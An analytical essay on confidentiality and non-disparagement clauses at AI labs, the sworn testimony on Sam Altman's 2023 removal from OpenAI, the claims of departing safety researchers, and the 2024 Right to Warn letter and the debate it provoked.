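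Kirsch posted the clause on X the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He said he objected to it in a formal protected disclosure in September, while still an employee, and that nothing changed.

The non-disparagement clause was part of a confidentiality agreement, so some coverage confused the two. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described staff as petitioning to have "the NDA" removed. The staff objected to the ban on criticism, and deleting it would leave their promise of confidentiality in place.

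After her interview, other British staff checked their own paperwork, and some found the same clause. 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ*, drawing on The Washington Post, reported that many had signed it as a condition of employment. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". Nobody outside Google has said how many contracts contain the clause.

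On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, including "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". According to NDTV, two current employees told The Washington Post that Google should also delete the clause from existing contracts. No report since then suggests that Google has done so.

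Even for new hires the concession is limited, because Google removed only the part of the ban that applies after they leave. A recruit who wants to criticise the company in public must still resign first. Google would probably defend the remaining ban on the grounds that most employers expect some loyalty from their staff. It said that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels, and that its policies forbid retaliation. Liguori described a different experience to the BBC: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*).

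A company in Google's position can reasonably worry about insiders' opinions. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), though sympathetic to the staff, observed that criticising her employer does not make an employee impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context, or just dislike a decision the company was entitled to make. But a lifetime ban also silences critics who are right, and Google can answer mistaken ones in public, where it has far more means of being heard than they do.

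### Signing on arrival and signing on departure

When Nanda left Anthropic, he knew what he had seen there and how much the company was offering, and he had a lawyer to explain what he was giving up. If he had refused, he would have lost only the payment. A recruit at Google DeepMind hasn't yet seen anything inside the company, so she can't judge how her silence might later harm her, let alone the public. Unless she can negotiate the clause away, she has to accept it or turn down the job.

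American start-ups appear to treat severance and employment agreements differently. One participant in the Anthropic discussion passed on advice from a private founders' forum that the big Silicon Valley law firms usually include non-disparagement in the severance template but not in the employment agreement, where it would be a red flag. This account is second-hand and covers only American practice. Anthropic's admission about its contracts abroad suggests that customs elsewhere may be looser.

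A non-disparagement clause in the hiring papers also binds people who would never have agreed to stay silent for money. Daniel Kokotajlo could refuse OpenAI's exit agreement, and people then knew that he had kept his right to criticise the company. If all new staff sign such a clause when they join, none of them can later show that they have kept that right.

Signing a non-disparagement clause when leaving a job is not always a freer choice than signing one when joining. Someone who has just lost her job and has rent to pay may find severance money very hard to turn down, while a recruit with offers from two other labs can go elsewhere. OpenAI's departing staff were in a worse position than either, since the company offered them only what they had already earned.

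### What section 43J makes void

British law partly protects DeepMind staff from the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it bars the worker from making a protected disclosure. This applies to settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, and to confidentiality promises as well as bans on criticism. Kirsch's clause had no exception for protected disclosures and Nanda's did, but the statute would protect the same reports in both cases because it applies even if the contract doesn't mention it.

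The words "to the extent" limit the rule to protected disclosures. A protected disclosure must convey information, and the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of a list of failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to somebody's health or safety. Because the list includes dangers that break no law, it helps safety researchers more than California's general whistleblower statute does. But opinions and disagreements over policy do not qualify on their own, so the ban on criticism still covers them unless another rule defeats it.

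Suppose a researcher has left DeepMind's London office and wants to say that internal tests showed a released model giving workable instructions for a nerve agent. Section 43J should free her to report those results to the company, her lawyer or a regulator responsible for the hazard. To go to a newspaper, she would also have to believe the information was substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and be acting reasonably in the circumstances. Normally she would need a further ground too, such as having already raised the matter with her employer.

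If she added that the managers who released the model were reckless, she could argue that this was part of the same disclosure. A tribunal might agree, but she would not know beforehand. If she also said that Google should not sell AI to armies at all, section 43J would probably not help her, because she would be objecting to a policy that may well be lawful. Much of what Liguori told the BBC was this kind of objection to policy.

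A former employee has to work out which of her statements would be protected before she speaks, and she bears the risk of getting it wrong. A cautious lawyer would tell her to leave out the doubtful ones. She may not consult a lawyer at all, since a contract that says "never" and mentions no exceptions gives her no reason to think she has any rights worth asking about. According to IBTimes UK, one current employee who doubted that the DeepMind clause was enforceable told The Washington Post, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

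That accusation of intent goes further than the evidence. Companies copy old templates, so the clause may not have been meant to intimidate anyone. Several DeepMind employees discovered it only after Liguori's interview, and it could not have deterred them before then. Many more of Google's British staff have read their clauses since October 2026, however, so it may deter some of them now.

### A promise not to enforce

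Google's assurance was worth having. Someone planning to leave DeepMind in November 2026 could reasonably expect to criticise the company without being sued, and Google would look dreadful if it sued after telling its staff and a national newspaper that it wouldn't. But deleting the non-disparagement clause would give her something the assurance does not.

Suppose she leaves this winter and publishes a critical book in 2031. If Google had deleted the clause, it would have no promise to sue her for breaking. But the clause is still in her contract, and her publisher's lawyers will find it. She would have to show them what the executive said on 30 October 2026, in an internal message she can no longer open. She would also have to persuade them that the statement covered books as well as interviews and that Google's new management still stood by it.

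English law would give her some protection. Courts can hold a company to a promise not to insist on its contractual rights if the other side has relied on it, but the company can often withdraw the promise by giving reasonable notice. She would have a good defence for an interview she gave while Google's assurance stood, but a weaker one for a book published after Google withdrew that assurance.

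The labs' concessions so far differ. OpenAI's release from its standard clause ended the obligation, whereas a promise not to enforce a clause only suspends it. Anthropic gave Nanda a full release because he asked, while its general statement offered not to enforce the clause over safety concerns. Google has offered not to enforce its clause against leavers and has given new recruits a contract without the lifetime term.

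Google may have practical reasons for stopping there, though neither of the following is very strong. Amending many contracts takes time, but a company can give up a right in a single letter to everyone concerned, without collecting new signatures, much as OpenAI did with its memo. Google's lawyers may also want to keep the clause for use against a former employee who spreads damaging falsehoods, but defamation law already deals with those. If Google really does not intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it, which is presumably why its staff keep asking.

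### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at the company, then called Facebook, from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. She agreed to the clause in her severance agreement, and years later published *Careless People*, a memoir about Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other executives. The book is about Meta at large rather than the safety of AI models, and she left before chatbots of the present kind existed. Her case is relevant here because Meta also trains advanced AI models and other labs have used the same kind of clause.

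Meta took her to arbitration and won an order that bars her from criticising the company or promoting the book. According to The News International's *Former Meta employees sues company, says it is trying to silence her*, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach of the clause. A muddled sentence in the article has Meta paying this sum, but the article later describes it as a financial threat that her lawsuit challenges, which makes sense only if the claim is against her. If every interview counted as one breach, twenty interviews would expose her to a claim of $1 million. A fixed sum also means that the company doesn't have to prove how much any particular remark cost it.

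The order stopped the author from talking about her book, but the book still became a bestseller. She attended an arts and literature festival in Britain despite Meta's opposition, and said nothing there because other speakers were criticising the company.

In June 2026 she sued Meta in a federal court in northern California. She asks the court to overturn the arbitration order and the severance agreement, which she says she signed under duress. She also alleges that people from Meta have followed her to public events, photographed her, and kept records even of occasions when she obeyed the order and did not criticise the company. Her lawyers say this is meant to frighten anyone else who might speak.

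Meta replied that she was "trying to use the courts to sell books" after an arbitrator had already found against her, and it called the memoir "disconnected from reality, disparaging and filled with falsehoods". If the book is as false as Meta says, the company could have sued for defamation, but it would have had to argue in open court about what was true. Under a non-disparagement clause, it can win without that argument. In Meta's favour, she signed the agreement she now wants to escape, and companies would have little reason to pay severance for promises they could not enforce.

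No court has yet ruled on her allegations, and she has a difficult case. American judges seldom overturn arbitrators' decisions. To prove duress, a person generally has to show that an improper threat left her no reasonable alternative to signing, and the nine years between her signature and her lawsuit will not help.

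## What departing OpenAI staff and directors disclosed, and what was later confirmed

An arbitrator has stopped Wynn-Williams from repeating her account of Meta, but OpenAI's best-known critics faced no such order. Between May and September 2024, a former director and three former researchers made specific public claims about the company. OpenAI disputed some of the claims and barely addressed others, and for a long time outsiders could do little but decide whom to believe.

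That changed with Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the organization's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned many of the people involved under oath, first in pretrial depositions and then before a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. Their testimony supports much of what the former director had said but adds very little on the researchers' claims.

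### What the directors did not hear

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2022 the charity's board controlled the company. Three of its nine members, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also ran the company day to day. The other six had jobs elsewhere and relied on those three for much of their information about it. On 17 November 2023 the board, by then down to six people, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within a week he was back. By then, three of the four directors who had voted him out, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, had left the board, while the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, remained.

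Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave her reasons in late May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. As an outside director she held no OpenAI equity, so the exit terms that worried staff gave OpenAI no leverage over her.

Toner's best-known claim was that nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Two members of the new board replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project, using a model that had already been available for months. They disputed the release's importance but did not say that anyone had told the board. Toner repeated the claim in a video deposition played to the jury. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she said she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very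 informed about things".

Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* pointed out. "Entire" can't be quite right, since Altman sat on the board. But two directors have now sworn to much the same thing, so the claim can be treated as confirmed. Toner's inference from it, that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him, is less certain. He may not have thought the release important enough to tell the board about, because hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular.

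Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested outside money in young AI companies under OpenAI's name. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Altman's response in court. He said he had held the controlling position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else in the role would have had tax problems. He also said he never received money from the fund. His account confirms that he controlled the fund, but whether he had told the directors remains unresolved, because he explained why he held the position and not whom he had informed.

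Her most serious claim was that Altman had, on several occasions, given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. The closest trial evidence is about the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the lawyers did not think a new model needed to go through it. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel, and testified that Altman's statement was untrue. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always" after a very long pause, according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026).

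DW reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so."

Murati heard Altman's statement herself, which makes her a much better witness to it than anyone else who has described it. But he was speaking to an executive, and Toner's claim was about what he told the board. In March 2025, Keach Hagey reported examples closer to that claim in The Wall Street Journal. In one, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, and Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. In another, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval, and the outside directors found out from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. If Hagey's account is right, so was Toner's, but Hagey's is not sworn evidence. Toner's claim is still undecided, though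 most of what has come out since supports it.

David Schizer, an expert on charities whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that no board could accept a chief executive who released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and lied about it. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume those facts, so his testimony is not evidence that they were true. Sutskever, who had written about the episode for the directors, testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

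Toner's remaining claim was that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, parts of which a LessWrong user posted, Sutskever calls it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. So Altman had a respectable argument for removing her and at least one colleague who agreed. Sutskever's evidence doesn't establish whether Altman also lied to other directors about it.

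### How the complaints travelled

Much of the evidence against Altman started with Murati, who had first complained to him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document, apparently shared with him, in which she wrote that constant panic and shifting priorities were causing chaos. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others.

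By the autumn of 2023 she was giving screenshots to Sutskever, who was talking to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, the three remaining outside directors. At their request, he put the screenshots into a 52-page memo, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three directors, using a form of disappearing email. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he testified that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

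The secrecy protected the people who had complained, but it also meant that hardly anyone checked their claims. The memo included a claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not ask Brockman about a damaging story about Brockman's earlier job, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

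That is a serious weakness in the memo, though it doesn't affect what Murati swore to from her own experience. Sutskever's timing also invites suspicion, because he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and it had grown since he left, so he had little to gain from making its chief executive look dishonest.

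Altman testified that after the vote, the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to elaborate. They told the staff no more than that. Within days, more than 750 employees, starting with Murati, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Murati said she wanted Altman back because the directors had not followed a process anyone could trust and the company was at risk of falling apart. Sutskever also signed, and Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he said he was trying to save the company from destruction.

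Hundreds of people demanded Altman's return without knowing that much of the case against him came from Mira Murati, whose name was at the top of their list. They might well have signed anyway, because a sale of staff shares was pending at a valuation of about $86 billion, and nobody would have bought the shares if all the staff had left. The directors had also given executives reason to distrust them. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. He also recalled brief talks that weekend about a merger with Anthropic. He opposed the merger, and he remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board.

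The directors could not have explained themselves fully without exposing Murati and Sutskever. But they could have asked the two for permission, or interviewed the people named in the memo, and then told staff that several executives had given consistent accounts. Sutskever thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

### An outside review without a report

When Altman returned, OpenAI promised an independent investigation. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale had found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security, led to the dismissal. It had also found that the old board had acted within its powers and that Altman's conduct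 "did not mandate removal".

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI released no written report on the review, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the directors who joined the board afterwards had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. The firm's evidence therefore reached only Taylor, Summers and perhaps a few colleagues, and everyone else received the conclusions Taylor and Summers drew from it. Zilis testified that this worried her more than anything else about the affair, although she had left the board months before the dismissal and knew no more about the review than other outsiders. Sutskever, whom the investigators had interviewed, had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he had been too far removed to judge the investigation.

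There are decent reasons to keep such a report private. Witnesses may have spoken in confidence, and a company that publishes its lawyers' findings can lose the right to keep related advice out of court. Musk had first sued OpenAI a week before the summary appeared. But the summary left out the finding outsiders most needed, whether Altman had misled the board.

The sworn evidence partly matches the summary. Everyone agrees that trust had broken down, and Murati called her own criticisms "completely management related", which supports OpenAI's position that the dispute was not about safety. McCauley's testimony makes it harder to separate management from safety. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when it expected the stakes for safety to rise. If directors can't trust what they are told about safety reviews, that is a safety problem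 even if nobody has shown them a dangerous product.

### Jan Leike and the fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 17 May 2024, Leike wrote on X that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team, Superalignment, had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for its experiments. As joint head of the team, he knew at first hand what it had asked for and what it got. He also wrote that he had been disagreeing with the company's leadership about priorities for quite some time, so the people who allocated computing power must have known his views long before he published them.

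The matter was of public interest because OpenAI had publicly committed in July 2023 to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. Four days after Leike's posts, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to receiving that share, and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its leaders' requests for more chips. He cited about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the matter.

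It is hard to say exactly what would have broken the promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. It might have meant to give this work 2,000 of them for all four years, 500 in each year, or a few at first and many at the end. If the company later owned 40,000 chips, even 2,000 would be only 5% of them. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after ten months, so a lawyer could argue that most of the computing power was not yet due.

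Altman replied to Leike that he was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". That summer, several senators asked whether the company would keep its 20% computing pledge, and Kwon answered that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, but the stated purpose was controlling superintelligence. If stopping today's ChatGPT from giving harmful answers also counts, OpenAI could reach 20% without giving Leike's researchers any more chips. Kwon didn't say how much any team had received.

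The trial did not supply one either. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another safety team, testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there, and that at the end of 2024 she learned it was dissolving her team. Piedmont Exedra's account of her cross-examination includes OpenAI's best answer to such criticism, which is that developing AI takes enormous computing power and commercial deals such as the one with Microsoft supply it. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed that computing power but thought the mission did not necessarily need it. Her evidence supports Leike on the company's general direction but can't show how many chips his team was refused.

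Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and resigned in the same week, gave a different reason for leaving. He said under oath that he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better. That doesn't contradict Leike, but it is a reason not to treat both resignations as support for the same complaint. Whether OpenAI gave the team too little computing power is unsettled. Leike says it did, as do Kahn's unnamed sources, and there are no figures to rebut them.

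### Two accounts of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked on the same team until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that the company had dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

By his account, he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or key methods. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, and a few weeks later, after a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the leaders about security. They were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI dismissed him months later, he said, it told him that the memo was the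 reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

The document Aschenbrenner allegedly leaked was a separate one, containing ideas about the safety and security measures that advanced AI would require. He agreed that he had shared it with three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

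OpenAI responded in July 2024, after Cade Metz of The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. A spokeswoman told Metz that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

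If she was right about the dates, the hack cannot be the incident that made Aschenbrenner write to the board, because he said that incident happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. Either there was a second incident that OpenAI has not described, or she or Aschenbrenner has the order wrong.

Neither side denies that he raised security concerns inside the company, and he admits giving a document to outsiders. They disagree about which of these led to his dismissal, and it could have been both. A company may be more likely to investigate a minor breach of confidentiality when the employee has already annoyed it. His personnel file would help to settle this, as would a comparison with how OpenAI treated others who showed drafts to outside researchers, but neither is public. Musk's case was about the charity and its money, and it has not resolved the reason for the dismissal.

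His claim in court would have been uncertain. Under California law, an employee who shows that a protected report contributed to his dismissal wins unless the employer proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. This test favours employees, but it applies only to protected reports, and a warning that a company's security is too weak for the spies it may face does not obviously disclose a breach of any law.

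### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 Toner and William Saunders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, along with two other witnesses who had worked at technology companies. Toner, who said little about Altman, told the senators that the leading labs were seriously trying to build human-level AI, which outsiders tended to treat as science fiction or marketing, and that some of the labs' staff thought it could be one to three years away. OpenAI publicly confirmed her main point in January 2025, when Altman wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build such a system. Toner had been in a position to know what insiders believed, but her testimony couldn't show whether they were right about the dates.

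Saunders resigned from OpenAI in early 2024, after three years there, because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions. He told the senators that the company's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This was accurate and already public, since OpenAI had written much the same in the safety document it released with the model five days earlier.

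His other main claim, which was new, was that for long periods weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An engineer inside the company is well placed to know this, and if he was right, the people responsible for security either knew about the weaknesses or should have. But he gave no dates, and the senators had only his word for it because they could not inspect the access records at a hearing.

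Aschenbrenner's warnings make the claim more plausible, but less than an independent source would, because he and Saunders had worked on the same research effort and may have drawn on the same conversations. Nothing that emerged in the trial settles whether the claim is true. An outside security firm could have checked it in 2024, but the evidence may no longer exist, because a company that fixes such a weakness has no particular reason to keep a record that outsiders can use.

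### What a lawsuit could compel

Compulsion made a large difference to what Murati disclosed. In March 2024, when The New York Times reported her part in Altman's removal, she told colleagues that she had never gone to the board about him and had only given feedback when individual directors asked for it. She left out the exchange about the safety review, which she later described when a lawyer asked her about it under oath and lying would have been a crime.

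A court can also order people to hand over documents, and the other side in a lawsuit wants the embarrassing ones and has a right to ask for them. A private promise of confidentiality doesn't entitle a witness to refuse, but judges protect real secrets by restricting who may see the papers. By the start of 2026, thousands of pages of evidence had become public, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Murati, Sutskever and Toner. WilmerHale had probably seen much of the same material two years earlier, but it was working for OpenAI, which decided what to publish.

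Each side also had a reason to test the other's witnesses. OpenAI's lawyer wanted to discredit Sutskever's memo, and so brought out the most useful facts about it, that much of it came from Murati and that Sutskever had checked little of it. Toner spoke on a podcast, where she could choose which stories to tell and the host couldn't easily test them.

Litigation leaves large gaps in what becomes public. Lawyers ask about whatever helps their clients, and the judge kept general arguments about the dangers of AI out of the trial. Sutskever's lawyer would not let him say how much his OpenAI equity was worth. Sutskever thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, but was not sure. He had also written a second memo, about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers complained they had never received. Few former employees could pay for a case like this. Musk could, but he also ran a competing AI company,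 which gave him a motive to bring out whatever made OpenAI look bad.

On 18 May 2026, the jury took about two hours to find against Musk because he had sued too late. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that he had three years to bring his claims and that the jurors did not rule on the merits. They found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), but he did not sue until 2024. The verdict was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

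The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his board. OpenAI can't fairly cite the verdict as proof that he was, and the verdict doesn't confirm the former directors' account either. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* describes the dispute as continuing, but a successful appeal would only reopen the question of whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed a charity. A court could settle that question without deciding how much computing power Leike's team received or why Aschenbrenner lost his job.

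## The Right to Warn letter and the dispute over trust inside the labs

Many of the people who could confirm or refute what Leike and Aschenbrenner said about OpenAI still have a duty of confidentiality to the company. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees asked the companies to relax that duty where AI safety is at stake, setting out four principles in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

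Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, among them Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The six anonymous signatories all came from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. Neel Nanda, by then at DeepMind, was the only current employee of either lab to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer, but wanted to show that the appeal was not just about OpenAI. Three eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

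### What the companies would have to promise

Under the first principle, a company would neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", and would not retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This goes further than OpenAI's concessions of May 2024, because a company can hinder a benefit without cancelling it. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi quotes a CNBC report that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. A uniform cap on former employees isn't retaliation, but a company that sets the caps could also set a lower one for a critic, which the principle would forbid.

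The signatories did not define "risk-related". Their examples range from deeper inequality to human extinction, so they evidently meant it broadly. But a lab could still argue that someone who objects to a lawful military contract is raising an ethical concern rather than a risk.

The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that staff can check for themselves that nobody will be able to trace them, rather than taking the company's word for it. A web form that opens only on a work laptop fails that test even if the lab never looks at the logs. The company would also have to let reports go to people its managers don't control.

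Third, the company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns about its technology with the public as well as with those three audiences, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Most labs would have to rewrite their confidentiality agreements to comply, since these usually cover all non-public information. On a generous reading, the safety tester in the earlier example could say that the testing was unfinished. A lab's lawyers would reply that she may voice a concern but not reveal the confidential facts behind it.

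Under the fourth principle, the company would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one exists. Until then, they argued, staff should remain free to go to the public.

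A company would thus have to waive in advance its right to dismiss or sue some people who break their confidentiality agreements. In return it would have some control over when that happens, because building a good channel would give it the right to hear a complaint before it is made public. But the signatories did not say who decides whether a channel is adequate, how long it may take before it has "failed", or what happens to someone who publishes and turns out to be wrong. They also did not repeat the exception for trade secrets here, so the only limit on what people could publish as a last resort is the word "unnecessarily".

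### The objection from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, answered the signatories in public that month. He agreed that most professions that manage serious risks end up with some protection for whistleblowers. He objected to publication as a last resort, and his argument, which thezvi quotes at length, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of what a lab keeps confidential is dangerous to release, however good the intentions.
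2. The letter would in effect let safety staff release it whenever their own judgement told them to.
3. Product teams discuss sensitive plans with safety staff because they trust them to keep confidences.
4. If safety staff reserve the right to publish, product teams will stop inviting them to meetings.
5. Safety staff who are not at the meeting cannot stop a bad launch, so launches will become less safe.

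Achiam did not state the last step, but without it he would only be describing an inconvenience for safety staff. He also thought the letter endangered a freedom they already had. He said lab leaders had long tolerated, and even supported, employees who talked publicly about AI catastrophe, on the one condition that they did not share confidential information. He would have accepted a request only to discuss risk without sharing such information. Thezvi doubted that this was the only condition, because the OpenAI employees he saw speaking in public did not sound free to say whatever they liked.

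OpenAI's official response was milder. A spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. According to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), the company also warned that disclosures could reach "bad actors" who would misuse the technology and harm America's lead in AI. That resembles the first step of Achiam's argument, but the company did not argue that disclosure rights would damage trust between colleagues. Google declined to comment.

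### The replies

The second step is the easiest to attack. Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, answered that they wanted a procedure for raising concerns that people would use. Thezvi, who summarises their replies, adds that companies, or at least OpenAI, would probably not create one unless failing to do so had consequences for them. On this view, the right to publish is mainly a way to press companies to set up a working procedure, and staff at a company that has one should rarely use that right.

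This is a good answer for a lab that has such a channel. The signatories themselves said that no lab had one in June 2024, so staff could have gone straight to the press. Even with a good channel, each employee would have to judge whether it had failed. Achiam exaggerated when he called this "carte blanche", but he was right that the letter left a lot to individual judgement.

Hilton gave the reason for accepting that. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, was thorough and well drafted. But if staff don't get enough time to apply it properly, they can complain only to the company that set the deadline, and the public cannot tell whether the company is keeping its commitment.

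Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed the fourth step from her own experience. Colleagues had sought her out to discuss launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they didn't want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her example shows that people will invite someone who can block their product into these discussions, but it only covers objections raised internally. A product manager might welcome those and still dread reading about the meeting in a newspaper, which is the harder part of Achiam's point to answer.

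The signatories' side can also point out that enforced silence destroys trust. After OpenAI's exit terms became public, a resigning employee wrote on an internal channel that their trust in the leadership was "completely broken", according to messages seen by CNBC. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the evaluator METR, wrote that she and many other lab employees had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few trusted people. She did not recall fear of losing money ever affecting what she said. She mainly blamed confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power, which can mean anything from a little less enthusiasm for research collaboration to making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. If people share their doubts only with close friends, a manager who hears no objection to a launch can't tell whether the staff agree with it or are being careful.

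Thezvi supported three of the letter's four principles but thought the right to publish went too far, because companies could not credibly promise not to retaliate and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He argued that in a real emergency people should break the rules and accept the consequences, though it was reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist them. This approach keeps the bar for leaking high, but it depends on someone being willing to sacrifice a career, and most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had not been willing to risk their equity.

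### A skipped test

Suppose a lab's policy requires it to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Three days before a launch, a researcher cannot find the test result, and her manager tells her that somebody has taken care of it.

If the lab has the kind of channel the signatories wanted, she reports this anonymously to the board, a regulator and an outside organisation. If another team ran the test under a different project name, a director with access to the records may find that out in an hour, and the launch goes ahead. If nobody ran the test, the board can postpone the release. Achiam's objection hardly applies in either case, since she has published nothing.

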